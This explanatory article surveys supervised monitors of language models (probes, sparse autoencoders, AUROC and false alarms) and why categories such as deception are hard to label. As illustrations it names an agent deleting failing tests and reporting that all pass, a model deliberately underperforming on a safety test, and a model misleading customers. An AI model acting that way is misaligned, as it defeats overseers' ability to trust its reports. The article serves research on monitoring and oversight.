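# Supervised monitoring of AI models: from well-defined relations to contested safety concepts

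## What does a supervised monitor do, and what makes a category crisp or fuzzy?

A supervised monitor is a classifier trained on labelled examples to report what a user has asked of a language model, what the model has written, or what is happening in its internal computation. AI companies want monitors to catch misuse and, more ambitiously, to catch models deceiving the people who run them. Google DeepMind already uses monitors in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how the company built them.

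Monitors come in two main designs. In one, a second language model classifies the text, which can double the cost of running the system if the second model is about as capable as the first. In the other, a small classifier called a probe uses numbers the monitored model has already computed, which adds very little cost. In both designs, someone has to decide which examples count as the thing to be caught.

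### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called an activation. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and its activations are each 4,096 numbers long. These numbers change with the content of the text, and a classifier can learn patterns in the changes.

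The simplest such classifier is the linear probe, which Kramár and colleagues credit to work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016. Write h for the activation. The probe computes a score

s = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The dot means: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results. In a toy case with two numbers instead of thousands, take h = (1.0, −0.5), w = (2, 1) and b = −0.5. The score is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The logistic function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 1 becomes 0.73, and a score of 4 becomes 0.98. Geometrically, the probe draws a flat boundary through the space of activations and reports which side of it a text falls on, and how far from it.

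A text has many tokens, so the designer also has to choose which activation to feed into the monitor. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tried both the last token's activation, which reflects everything before it, and the average activation over all tokens.

The weights come from training. A researcher labels each text 1 if the category applies and 0 if it does not, runs the texts through the model, and stores the activations from one layer. An optimiser then adjusts w and b so that the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible, leaving the monitored model unchanged. The usual measure of mismatch is cross-entropy. If the probe outputs p, the penalty is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when the label is 0. For the toy output of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 if the label is 1 and 1.31 if it is 0.

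Only the labels tie the score to a concept such as birth city or deception, because the formula itself refers to neither. Training will use anything in the activations that predicts the labels.

### Thresholds, AUROC and false alarms

The operator turns a score into an alarm by picking a threshold and flagging everything above it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags at that threshold. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but lets more harmful cases through. Abdelwahab and colleagues use 0.5, which is reasonable when the examples are half positive and half negative and both errors matter equally, but live traffic seldom meets these conditions. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates on a separate set of examples. They give the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

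Another method is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate first, then set the threshold that produces it on a batch of harmless text. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) did this for a deception probe with 1,000 ordinary instruction-following samples. Certifying a lower rate requires a larger batch. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, and 2,995 cases for a rate of 0.1%. Gao also points out that false alarms compound over repeated checks. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during one task, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one.

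Researchers who compare probes usually want a figure that does not depend on anyone's threshold, and the standard choice is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Suppose two deceptive texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The deceptive text scores higher in three of the four pairs of one deceptive and one honest text, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC averages over all pairs, a monitor can do well on it and still be useless to an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms. A few harmless cases with very high scores barely change the average, but to avoid flagging them, the operator has to set the threshold so high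 that the monitor misses most of the bad cases.

Rarity makes this worse. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad cases while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 cases, it catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting model misbehaviour, applies the psychologists' term "base-rate fallacy" to this problem, in which a detector with good nominal performance still produces mostly false alarms because the event is rare. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, raises the share of correct alarms to 47%, according to a calculation in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026). A detector's AUROC is the same however rare the bad cases are. The kind of harmless traffic matters too, as *What Standard Evaluations Hide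 About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) stresses, because harmless cases that resemble bad ones set off more alarms than routine ones do.

A high AUROC also doesn't establish what a score measures. Klein (2026) demonstrates this in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. To illustrate with restaurant reviews, let T be 1 if a review praises the service and N be 1 if it praises the food, with each 0 otherwise. Compare two scores meant to measure opinion of the service, s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N. Under s₂, every review that praises the service scores at least 1 and every other review scores at most 0.5, so s₂ has an AUROC of 1, as does s₁. But s₂ also changes when the reviewer changes their mind about the food alone, so it partly measures opinion of the food. Klein connects this to construct validity, the question in psychological testing of whether a score supports the interpretation people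 give it.

For deception, the obvious candidate for N is falsehood. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind research on misaligned models, collects false statements made without any attempt to deceive: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", a translated lie, an actor rehearsing a scene. If every deceptive training example contains a false sentence and no honest example does, a deception probe and a falsehood probe fit the labels equally well. A researcher can fix this by adding sarcastic and rehearsed falsehoods to the training data with the label "honest", but this requires someone to know the right labels.

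### Four ways a category can be fuzzy

A monitor might be used to detect whether a prompt asks for a person's birth city, or whether a model is being deceptive. The first category is crisp, meaning that an agreed rule and an available record fix the correct label. A researcher can start from a table of people and birthplaces, write a question like "In which city was Marie Curie born?" for every row, and then add other questions about the same people. The label follows from how the researcher built the prompt, and anyone can check it. This makes birth city a good first test of what a probe can do.

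No such table exists for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a deception detector requires examples that people can confidently label deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently lack them. A category is fuzzy when its label is vague, contested, hidden from observation or applied to unlike cases. Alignment researchers often use "fuzzy" more loosely. *Alignment is not solved*, for instance, applies it to work that people do not know how to evaluate reliably, such as exercising research taste. This looser usage groups together problems that need different solutions.

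A vague category has borderline cases. If a coding agent reports that a job is "nearly finished", the report is true when 95 of 100 steps are done and misleading when 20 are done, but somewhere in between careful labellers will start to give different answers. A rule can settle these cases by setting an arbitrary line that everyone can apply. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height, and a labelling guide could similarly require at least 90 of the 100 steps for "nearly finished".

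A cut-off resolves much less disagreement when people define the category differently, as they do with fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) argues that when computer scientists seem to be debating which formula captures fairness, they are really debating what fairness is, and that this is a debate about values. Two labellers with opposing definitions can each be consistent and still disagree about cases that neither finds difficult.

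The philosopher W. B. Gallie named disputes of this sort in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He observed that when people dispute whether a painting is in oils or tempera, they agree about what the words mean, so examining the paint can settle the matter. If they dispute whether the painting is a work of art, they may disagree about the proper use of "work of art" itself. For Gallie, people use an essentially contested concept to credit something with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders, and it can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side also knows that others contest its use of the concept. One of Gallie's examples is democracy, which can mean primarily the majority's power to choose and remove governments, equal access to political office, or continuous participation by citizens. Gallie thought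 such disputes could go on forever with respectable arguments on every side.

Some safety terms fit this account better than others, and honesty fits fairly well. Deception is a term of blame, so it fails Gallie's first condition as written, although people can clearly disagree about it in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* notes that theorists often regard power as essentially contested, but that others disagree.

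A committee probably couldn't settle a contested category for good by writing a longer definition. In 1945 Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture, which is that however tightly people define a word, a case may turn up that neither past usage nor the facts decide. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size. Shapiro and Roberts discuss a more practical example, the word "mother", which becomes unclear once technology can separate the woman who produces the ovum, the woman who carries the foetus and the woman who brings up the child. People can extend the old word in different directions and may disagree about which extension is right, which is one way a category becomes contested. "Lie" and "intend" seem vulnerable to this because people developed them to describe humans, in whom believing, wanting and speaking are usually connected. It is not obvious that they are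 connected in the same way in a language model.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann did not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Similarly, a label can be uncertain because the word's meaning doesn't settle the case, or because nobody can observe the fact that would settle it. For example, when a model gets a chemistry question wrong in a safety test, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and be holding back. Everyone might accept the same definition of deliberate underperformance and still be unable to label the case, because the deciding fact is inside the model. A longer labelling guide or more labellers would not help. Social scientists have a milder version of this problem with socioeconomic status, which, as Jacobs and Wallach explain, they cannot observe and must infer from things like income, education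 and occupation. For a probe, the problem is circular, because the probe is meant to reveal the model's internal state, but training it requires examples in which somebody already knows that state.

The last kind of fuzziness arises when one word covers unlike behaviours. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, sets separate targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation. An agent writing a sales report might invent a figure, leave out a bad quarter, or call the results "broadly in line with expectations" when they were not. A linear probe must score all three behaviours with one set of weights, though they may not look alike in the activations. Gallie had a similar concern, and added two conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a "radically confused" term that hides two or more separate ones. The rival users must trace their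 concept back to a shared exemplar, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain the original achievement. If a category is only mixed, the repair is easier in principle, because developers can split it and train a monitor for each part.

A single concept, such as deception, can have all four problems at once. An agent might run 200 software tests, delete the three that fail, and report that all tests pass. The report is literally true, and people disagree about whether a true statement can be deceptive. The agent may have represented the three tests as faulty or as inconvenient, and the transcript may not show which. The behaviour is part concealment and part equivocation. Even if deleting three tests without mentioning it counts as deceptive, a labeller still has to decide whether deleting one that hardly mattered does too.

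"Crisp" and "fuzzy" are the ends of a range. Jacobs and Wallach give examples that run from height to socioeconomic status to fairness, and even measuring height requires decisions about shoes, hair and people who use wheelchairs. Birth city also has borderline cases, since "Where is Kant from?" may or may not be about his birth city. Ambition, one of the concepts Abdelwahab and colleagues defined, is fuzzier. Its boundaries are vague, but a labeller who has the definition can find all the relevant evidence in the text. Deception is close to the fuzzy end of the range.

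Categories differ in which of the four features they have, so experiments can begin to separate the features' effects. If probes fail on ambition even with a written definition, vagueness may be the cause. If they succeed on ambition but fail on deception, the more likely causes are rival definitions, hidden facts and the variety of things people call deceptive.

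## How well does supervision work on a relation such as birth city?

Supervision works very well when the label is as clear as "this question asks for a birth city", at least in a small, tidy setting. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) taught a language model facts about 1,000 invented people, then trained a second network to identify which kind of fact a question was asking for. The second network was right every time on the question wordings it had trained on, and 91% of the time on new ones.

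Yang and colleagues used invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city drawn from lists such as 50 American cities and 341 universities. They generated five short biographies of each person from templates, trained GPT-2 to memorise the biographies, and then trained it to answer questions about the people. The model has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, which is tiny by current standards.

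Each attribute had four question templates, two used for training and two held back for testing. For birth city, the training templates were "Where was [name] born?" and "In what city was [name] born?", and the test templates were "What is [name]'s birth city?" and "Can you tell me the birth city of [name]?" The label is the attribute being asked about, and the second network takes as input GPT-2's activation at the last token of the question, just before the answer begins.

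### A sparse autoencoder with reserved slots

A linear probe could do this job, but Yang and colleagues also wanted to change the model's answers, so they used a sparse autoencoder. The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because, as Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, explain, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a much longer list of numbers, called features. Most features are zero for any given text, and the hope is that each will respond to one concept. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

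z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here h is the activation, z is the list of features, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from z. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d contains the 768 numbers that one feature contributes to ĥ.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder trains without labels, so researchers have to search its features afterwards for any that match a concept they care about, and they may not find one. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that the concepts users want are often absent from the autoencoders of models that handle images and text. AlignSAE avoids the search by reserving six features, called slots, for the six attributes. At least 10,000 other features are free to represent everything else.

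Training starts with 100 passes through the data on reconstruction alone. It then runs for another 500 passes with four losses, which are penalties that the optimiser tries to reduce. The first rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features:

L₁ = mean of (ĥᵢ − hᵢ)² + 0.001 × mean of |zⱼ|

The first mean is over the 768 numbers in the activation, and the second is over the free features.

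The alignment loss is where the labels come in. It converts the six slot values into probabilities that add up to 1, then applies cross-entropy:

p(r) = exp(z_r) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

L₂ = −log p(correct attribute)

Suppose a question asks for a birth city, the birth-city slot has a value of 4, and the other five slots have a value of 0. The probability of "birth city" is then 0.92 and the penalty is 0.09. If all six slots have the same value, that probability falls to one in six and the penalty rises to 1.79.

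A decorrelation loss discourages the free features from duplicating what is in the slots:

L₃ = Σᵣ Σⱼ Cov(z_r, zⱼ)²

The sum is over every pair of a slot r and a free feature j. Cov is the covariance between them, which is far from zero when they rise and fall together.

The last loss concerns the answer. A small extra network takes the single number in the correct slot and tries to predict the first token of the answer:

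L₄ = −log q(first token of the answer)

where q is the probability that this network gives to the right token. This pushes the slot to carry some information about the answer as well as about the type of question. The total loss is L₁ + L₂ + 0.01 L₃ + 0.5 L₄.

### How accurately the slots identify the question

The results depend heavily on the layer. At layer 6, the correct slot had the highest value of the six for every question in a training wording (a slot accuracy of 1.00), and accuracy on the two held-out templates was 0.912. At layer 0, the earliest, slot accuracy was 0.238 even on the training wordings, not much better than the 0.167 expected from guessing. Yang and colleagues explain this by suggesting that early layers mostly process local features of individual tokens and have not yet formed a representation of the whole question's meaning. However, layer 6's reconstruction error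 is about 1,100 times that of layer 0.

The held-out templates are quite easy because most of them name the attribute directly. Yang and colleagues also had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write new paraphrases, and some were very indirect, such as one asking for "the calendar date that marks Todd Raul Hanson's arrival". GPT-2 often couldn't answer such questions, so the main tests left them out. This was a sensible way to separate failures of the slots from failures of GPT-2. But people using a real system will often phrase questions indirectly, and the 0.912 figure is weak evidence of how well the slots would work on those questions.

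### The swap test

High slot accuracy shows that an activation contains information about the question, but not that GPT-2 uses the information in the slot to produce its answer. To test whether it does, Yang and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 answer a different question from the one in the prompt.

One of their examples starts with "Where was Angela Maddox Gates born?", which asks for a birth city. GPT-2 processes the question up to layer 6, producing an activation h. The researchers pick the birth-date slot and take its column of the decoder, v. They replace h with h + 2v and let the remaining layers run as usual. GPT-2 answers "27, November, 1950". The researchers then look up Gates in their table, find that this is the right birth date, and count the swap as a success. (They also describe a slightly different edit, which sets the original slot to zero and the new one to the chosen strength,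 then decodes the result.)

This test is demanding because the answer has to be correct for that person. If adding v only made GPT-2 more likely to write dates, the date it wrote would very rarely be Gates's. A success therefore suggests that the edit has redirected GPT-2's retrieval of facts about Gates.

At layer 6, 84.7% of swaps succeeded, compared with 4.0% at layer 0. Success also depended heavily on the strength of the edit, which is the number multiplying v. At layer 6, the success rate rose from 54% at a strength of 1 to about 85% at 2, then fell to 23% at 10. The abstract of *AlignSAE* reports 94.8% for the same kind of single-step question, but the paper doesn't state the layer or strength used. The 84.7% figure is the better one to rely on because its setting is known (layer 6, strength 2, averaged over 1,000 examples).

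Of the 154 swaps that failed at strength 2, 116 produced an answer of the right type but the wrong value. In one such failure at strength 10, the researchers tried to turn a question about Jesse Kian Tate's university into one about Tate's major, and GPT-2 answered "Geography" instead of "Physical Therapy".

In ablations, Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and concluded that reliable swaps need every component of the training. Skipping the initial reconstruction-only stage, for instance, raised a measure of redundancy among the free features from 4.76 to 157.80. Most strikingly, an autoencoder trained without labels, only for reconstruction and sparsity, spread each attribute over hundreds or thousands of features, whereas AlignSAE concentrated it in about one.

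### Reading a relation is easier than controlling the answer

A second experiment used two-step questions about 20 relations between people, such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" In the data, Dominic reports to Avery and Gerald is a friend of Dominic, so GPT-2 should write "Dominic Gerald". The slot for "reports to" should be highest as GPT-2 produces the first name, and the slot for "friend of" should be highest as it produces the second.

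The correct slot was highest 100% of the time at both steps, but swaps succeeded only 7.86% of the time at the best strength. With an autoencoder trained without labels, swaps succeeded 1.5% to 2.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the edit changing only one token's activation at one layer, while GPT-2 computes the second name using information from all the earlier tokens.

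During training, the slots at the first step identified the relation 38.4% of the time after 10 passes through the data and 100% after 40, but GPT-2's accuracy on new questions improved only later. A monitor can therefore correctly identify the relation in a question even when the model gets the answer wrong.

In this experiment, an ordinary linear probe identified the relation from GPT-2's activations with about 100% accuracy, so a monitor that only has to name the relation doesn't need a sparse autoencoder. AlignSAE did better than the probe at swaps, but the case for using sparse autoencoders to control models is also disputed. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of steering language models and found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

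Yang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with 91 relations from FB15K, a dataset of real-world facts, using up to 90 entities for each relation. Accuracy was 98.7% on the training questions and 75.7% on unseen wordings and entities, still far above the 1.1% expected from guessing. The two relations with clearly weak results had only four and six entities to learn from. The list also contains near-duplicates, including two entries for the sports played at an Olympic Games. A question about Olympic sports could fit either entry, and its label depends on which one the researchers started from. Such overlaps may explain some of the errors, and they show that relations can become less clearly distinct as the list grows, even when every fact in it is on record.

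### Did the model already have one slot per relation?

The slots match the attributes neatly because the alignment loss penalises any other arrangement. When Yang and colleagues trained without this loss, the match disappeared, as they expected, because nothing then encouraged any single feature to represent a single attribute. A slot accuracy of 1.00 means that GPT-2's activations contain enough information to identify the attribute, and that training can gather this information in one slot. GPT-2 itself may store the information quite differently. The swaps show that the slot's direction can influence GPT-2's answers, but other directions might too.

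Earlier work tried to recover relations from a model's own computation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model called GPT-J gets from a subject, such as Miles Davis, to an answer, such as "trumpet". They approximated this step with a linear formula:

answer vector ≈ βWs + b

where s is the activation for the subject. W describes how the answer vector changes when s changes slightly, averaged over eight example facts. β is a constant that corrects for W underestimating the size of the change. Because W and b come directly from GPT-J, there is no probe to train.

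Hernandez and colleagues tried the formula on 47 relations, and in 48% of them it reproduced GPT-J's answer for most subjects. They also ran a forerunner of the swap test, using the formula in reverse to edit the activation for Miles Davis so that GPT-J would predict "guitar". But for the chief executives of companies, no linear method they tried matched GPT-J's answers more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could correctly name 69 of them. "Chief executive" is about as well defined as "birth city", so a well-defined label doesn't guarantee that a linear method can recover the answer. AlignSAE's slots have the easier task of identifying what kind of answer the question calls for.

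Linear decoders can also pick up a broader property than the relation they are named after. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's decoder to the subjects of every other relation. A decoder for the gender a model associates with an occupation also worked on university degrees and personal characteristics, with around 65% accuracy. The relations "city in country" and "name birthplace" shared a general "country" property. Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders mostly extract coarse properties like these.

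A decoder labelled "birthplace" might therefore respond to any association between a name and a country. This is the validity problem that Klein raised, and it can arise even for a well-defined category. AlignSAE's training data include questions about work cities, so the birth-city slot has to learn something narrower than "city", but the data don't force it to distinguish the city where someone was born from the city where they grew up.

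### What the birth-city task supplies, and what deception lacks

Yang and colleagues' task has a closed list of categories, exactly one correct label per question, a table of true answers, and an intervention whose result they can check. Suppose a developer wanted to build a slot for "intent to deceive" in the same way, to catch a customer-service model that tells customers refunds take five days when company policy says ten.

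The closed list causes a problem even in the AlignSAE experiment. Every question asks for one of six attributes, and the alignment loss divides all the probability among them, with no option for "none of these". If someone asked where Angela Maddox Gates went on holiday, one of the six slots would still receive the highest probability. For the refund message, the developer would need to list every alternative to intent to deceive, such as the model misreading the policy, relying on an outdated one, guessing, or following an instruction to sound reassuring. The developer could write such a list but could not know whether it was complete.

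The requirement of exactly one label is easier to relax. A question about a birth city isn't also about an employer, but a model might intend both to mislead a customer and to comfort them. A separate yes-or-no probe for each category would allow both labels, though the developer would still have to know which labels were correct.

The table settles this for birth city. For the refund message, the company's policy shows that the statement is false, but no record shows why the model made it. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked it to complete the same sentence. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. When they applied the linear formula for the relevant relation to GPT-J's activations, the true answer came first 54% of the time and was in the top three 71% of the time.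 So a researcher with a table of facts can sometimes show that a model is writing a falsehood while the correct answer is present in its activations. But GPT-J was probably continuing a repeated pattern, and few people would say that it intended to deceive.

Deception also lacks the last item, a checkable intervention. The developer could strengthen a supposed deception slot and see whether the model made more false statements. If it did, the slot might represent deception, but it might equally represent role-play, carelessness or a tendency to say what customers want to hear. The researchers could predict the exact answer for Gates in advance, but an intention to deceive doesn't imply any particular sentence, so the developer would have no comparable prediction to check.

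Naming a slot after a vague concept doesn't solve any of this. The 20 relations in the two-step experiment include "admires", "blames" and "forgives", which aren't well defined in ordinary life but are in the experiment, because the researchers decided who admires whom and wrote the questions to match. If they had added "deceives" and asked "Who is deceived by Avery?", a slot might well have identified such questions perfectly. But it would have detected only that a question was about deception, which doesn't help determine whether GPT-2 is deceiving the person who asked.

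Yang and colleagues designed AlignSAE for predefined lists of discrete concepts. They argue that this suits most real-world fields of knowledge, including biomedicine, finance and law, whose concepts they describe as "deterministic entries in structured ontologies, not fuzzy categories". That is plausible for a database of genes or a list of company filings. Law is a less convincing example, because fraud cases often depend on whether somebody intended to deceive, which courts have to decide from indirect evidence.

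## Can a probe learn an abstract category once someone writes a definition?

Probes can learn vague categories such as ambition and envy if someone first defines what counts. Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote definitions of four abstract concepts, which have no lookup table of examples, and trained linear probes to detect them. In the middle of Llama-3-8B, the probes correctly classified 90% to 96% of new examples.

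### Writing the definition and building the examples

The four concepts were ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. For each one, the researchers drafted a definition and had a language model write examples without seeing the draft. They labelled the examples individually, using both the draft and their intuition. This exposed features they were relying on but had left out of the definition, so they added those and removed others that didn't matter. After two or three rounds, the definition of ambition became "a character's desire to achieve a goal, higher status, or result" through effort, skill or courage.

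The researchers next needed texts that differed in the concept and in as little else as possible. They took 30,000 short passages from free e-books and had OpenAI's GPT-4o imitate each one twice, once with the concept and once without. In one passage, a Miss Anstice says she wants the girls to understand something. In the ambitious imitation, Jake announces, "I aim to reach a million followers this year", and in the other, Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. The two imitations have much the same grammatical structure, so a probe can't use it to tell them apart. The researchers also threw out pairs containing words such as "ambitious" or "aspire".

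GPT-4o might not always write what the researchers asked for, so they gave it the definition in a separate prompt and had it label every example again. They kept a pair only if its two halves received opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept.

To check GPT-4o's labels, four people labelled 397 ambition examples and 500 envy examples. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75 for both concepts. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If the labels were evenly split, 0.75 would mean that two annotators picked at random agreed on 87.5% of examples. Only one person labelled the examples for democracy and investigation, so agreement can't be measured for those. GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones 98% of the time for ambition, 93% for envy and 92% for the other two.

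The table gives the accuracy of probes that read the last token's activation at three of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 81% | 91% | 92% |
| Investigation | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| Democracy | 79% | 96% | 95% |
| Envy | 84% | 95% | 94% |

The highest score, 96%, is for democracy, one of Gallie's examples of an essentially contested concept. The task avoided the dispute by using a single written definition, which placed decision-making power in the people, directly or through representatives, and added equal rights, the rule of law and accountable leaders. Someone who thinks democracy is mainly the power to remove a government might reject one of the positive examples, in which a speaker suggests that "perhaps the online community could decide". The score measures how well the probe reproduces GPT-4o's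 application of one definition, so it doesn't show that the probe detects democracy as other people define it.

### Could the probes be spotting words?

As a control, Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels and tested them on the real ones. Accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer. They took this as evidence that the probes read the concept from the model's activations rather than learning it themselves.

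The control rules out less than that, because a probe trained on random labels learns nothing useful about the real ones and should score about 50% whatever cue the original probe used. If the ambitious examples contained words like "reach" and "win" more often, for instance, the original probe could do well by detecting those words, and the shuffled version would still fall to 50%.

Another of their results suggests that vocabulary does matter. At layer 0, before the model has processed any context, each token's activation represents that token alone. A probe given the average of these activations identified ambition 87% of the time, so most of the accuracy is available from the words without their order. The templates controlled for sentence structure and a few obvious giveaways, but sentences about different things still use different words.

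The researchers reply that this only works for short texts. For each concept, they generated 50 stories of 32 sentences, with the concept present in only two linking sentences. On average, the output of the last-token ambition probe rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell below it elsewhere. A probe given the running average of all activations didn't show this pattern, because the 30 irrelevant sentences outweighed the two relevant ones. This is decent evidence that the last-token probe responds to the meaning of the current sentence, though it might be responding to the sentence's vocabulary instead.

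### Toxicity, style and private information

*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) tests supervision on categories with very different kinds of label. Its method, G-SAE, reserves one feature of a sparse autoencoder for each labelled concept, as AlignSAE does, but gives each of these features its own yes-or-no loss. All the reserved features can therefore be near zero when no concept applies.

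The researchers used three datasets with Llama-3-8B. The first contained Shakespeare's lines and modern versions of them, and each text was labeled by its source. The second marked 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers, word by word. The third contained text with toxicity scores from 0 to 1, which the researchers split into two labels at 0.5, so comments that scored 0.49 and 0.51 would get opposite labels.

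In an autoencoder trained with labels, the best single feature identified private information with 91% accuracy, Shakespearean style with 89% and toxicity with 78%. Without labels, the best single feature reached about 70% for each, so labels helped with all three but least with toxicity. Removing the best toxicity feature lowered accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for style, because other features carried much of the same information. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity is more complex and that splitting it into parts such as hate speech and profanity might help, which fits the idea that one word can cover several unlike behaviours.

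However, there are other explanations. The method labels every token in a toxic text "toxic", even if only one word is offensive, whereas Shakespearean style can show in most of a sentence. The ranking of the categories also changes with the setup. Toxicity scored higher than private information both when the researchers added labels from the start (79% against 64%) and when they added them to an already trained autoencoder (83% against 76%). The experiment supports the claim that labels help with fuzzy categories, but it doesn't reliably show how much fuzziness lowers the scores.

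### A company policy as the definition

The most ambitious test so far concerns cyber misuse, a category that a company wants to block. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe is a small, nonlinear recurrent network with about 350,000 weights. It updates a running memory as each token arrives and outputs a harm score for that token.

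Reflection AI trained it on more than 52,000 conversations, many of them long sessions in which Beam or another model used software tools. A language model cut each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, because a single label would have been too crude for a session where a harmful request might be followed by a refusal and then an hour of ordinary work. A language-model judge then labelled each chunk by working through a fixed graph of questions about the company's cyber policy, using the conversation up to that point. When the judge was unsure of an answer, it turned to more specific questions or followed both branches. A chunk received a label only if every path the judge could take led to the same outcome.

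Training on labeled chunks of conversations, rather than on whole conversations with a single label, made a large difference to what the probe learned. Alfano and colleagues trained matching probes on each kind of label and compared them by an AUROC restricted to false-positive rates of up to 10%. In one comparison, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 at identifying harmful requests, while the conversation-trained probe scored 0.641. The conversation-trained probe was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947.

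In the main comparison, the researchers tested the finished probe against three text monitors, which were general-purpose language models given the policy in a prompt. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. On the test set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, the best text monitor at this setting, caught 72.7%.

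Part of this gap comes from the probe flagging more chunks. It flagged 10.8% of those labelled harmless, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. But the probe also ranked the chunks better, with a restricted AUROC of 0.884 compared with 0.781. Most of its false alarms were in conversations that also contained harm, where it flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. When the researchers read some of these chunks, many seemed to contain harmful content that the judge had missed.

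A more serious problem is that the same labelling process produced both the training labels and the test labels. Kimi K3 was given the policy, but not the million examples of how the judge applied it that the probe trained on. If the judge consistently misread a rule, the probe would learn the same error and be scored as correct, while a text monitor that applied the rule properly would be scored as wrong. On an outside benchmark of single requests, the probe's lead was much smaller. It caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. At low false-positive rates, all three text monitors ranked these requests better than the probe did. The probe's familiarity with the judge may explain only part of the difference between the two tests, because single requests are also unlike the long sessions it trained on.

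### One request through the graph

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Scan these 200 addresses and list every machine running outdated software." The user might be an administrator preparing to install updates or an attacker looking for machines to break into.

Alfano and colleagues divide cyber techniques into three groups. Purely defensive techniques, such as developing patches, are always harmless, and purely offensive ones, such as stealing credentials, are always harmful. Dual-use techniques, such as network scanning, are harmful only when the purpose is offensive or malicious.

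In a simplified graph built on these rules, the judge would first decide whether the request involves a cyber technique, and then which group the technique belongs to. Since scanning is dual-use, the judge would then have to look for the user's purpose earlier in the conversation. It would label the request harmful if the user has said they want to find a way into a competitor's network, and harmless if the user runs the network and wants to update it.

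The user might instead have described the job as a training exercise on an isolated practice network. Under the policy, calling a job an exercise is not a general excuse, and containment "must apply to every relevant operation", so the judge has to check the addresses. If ten of the 200 belong to machines on the public internet, the exercise doesn't excuse scanning those ten.

If the user has given no reason for a request, the judge follows both branches from the question about purpose. One ends in "harmful" and the other in "harmless", so the request stays unlabelled. The probe still receives it as context, but it doesn't count towards the training loss or the test score.

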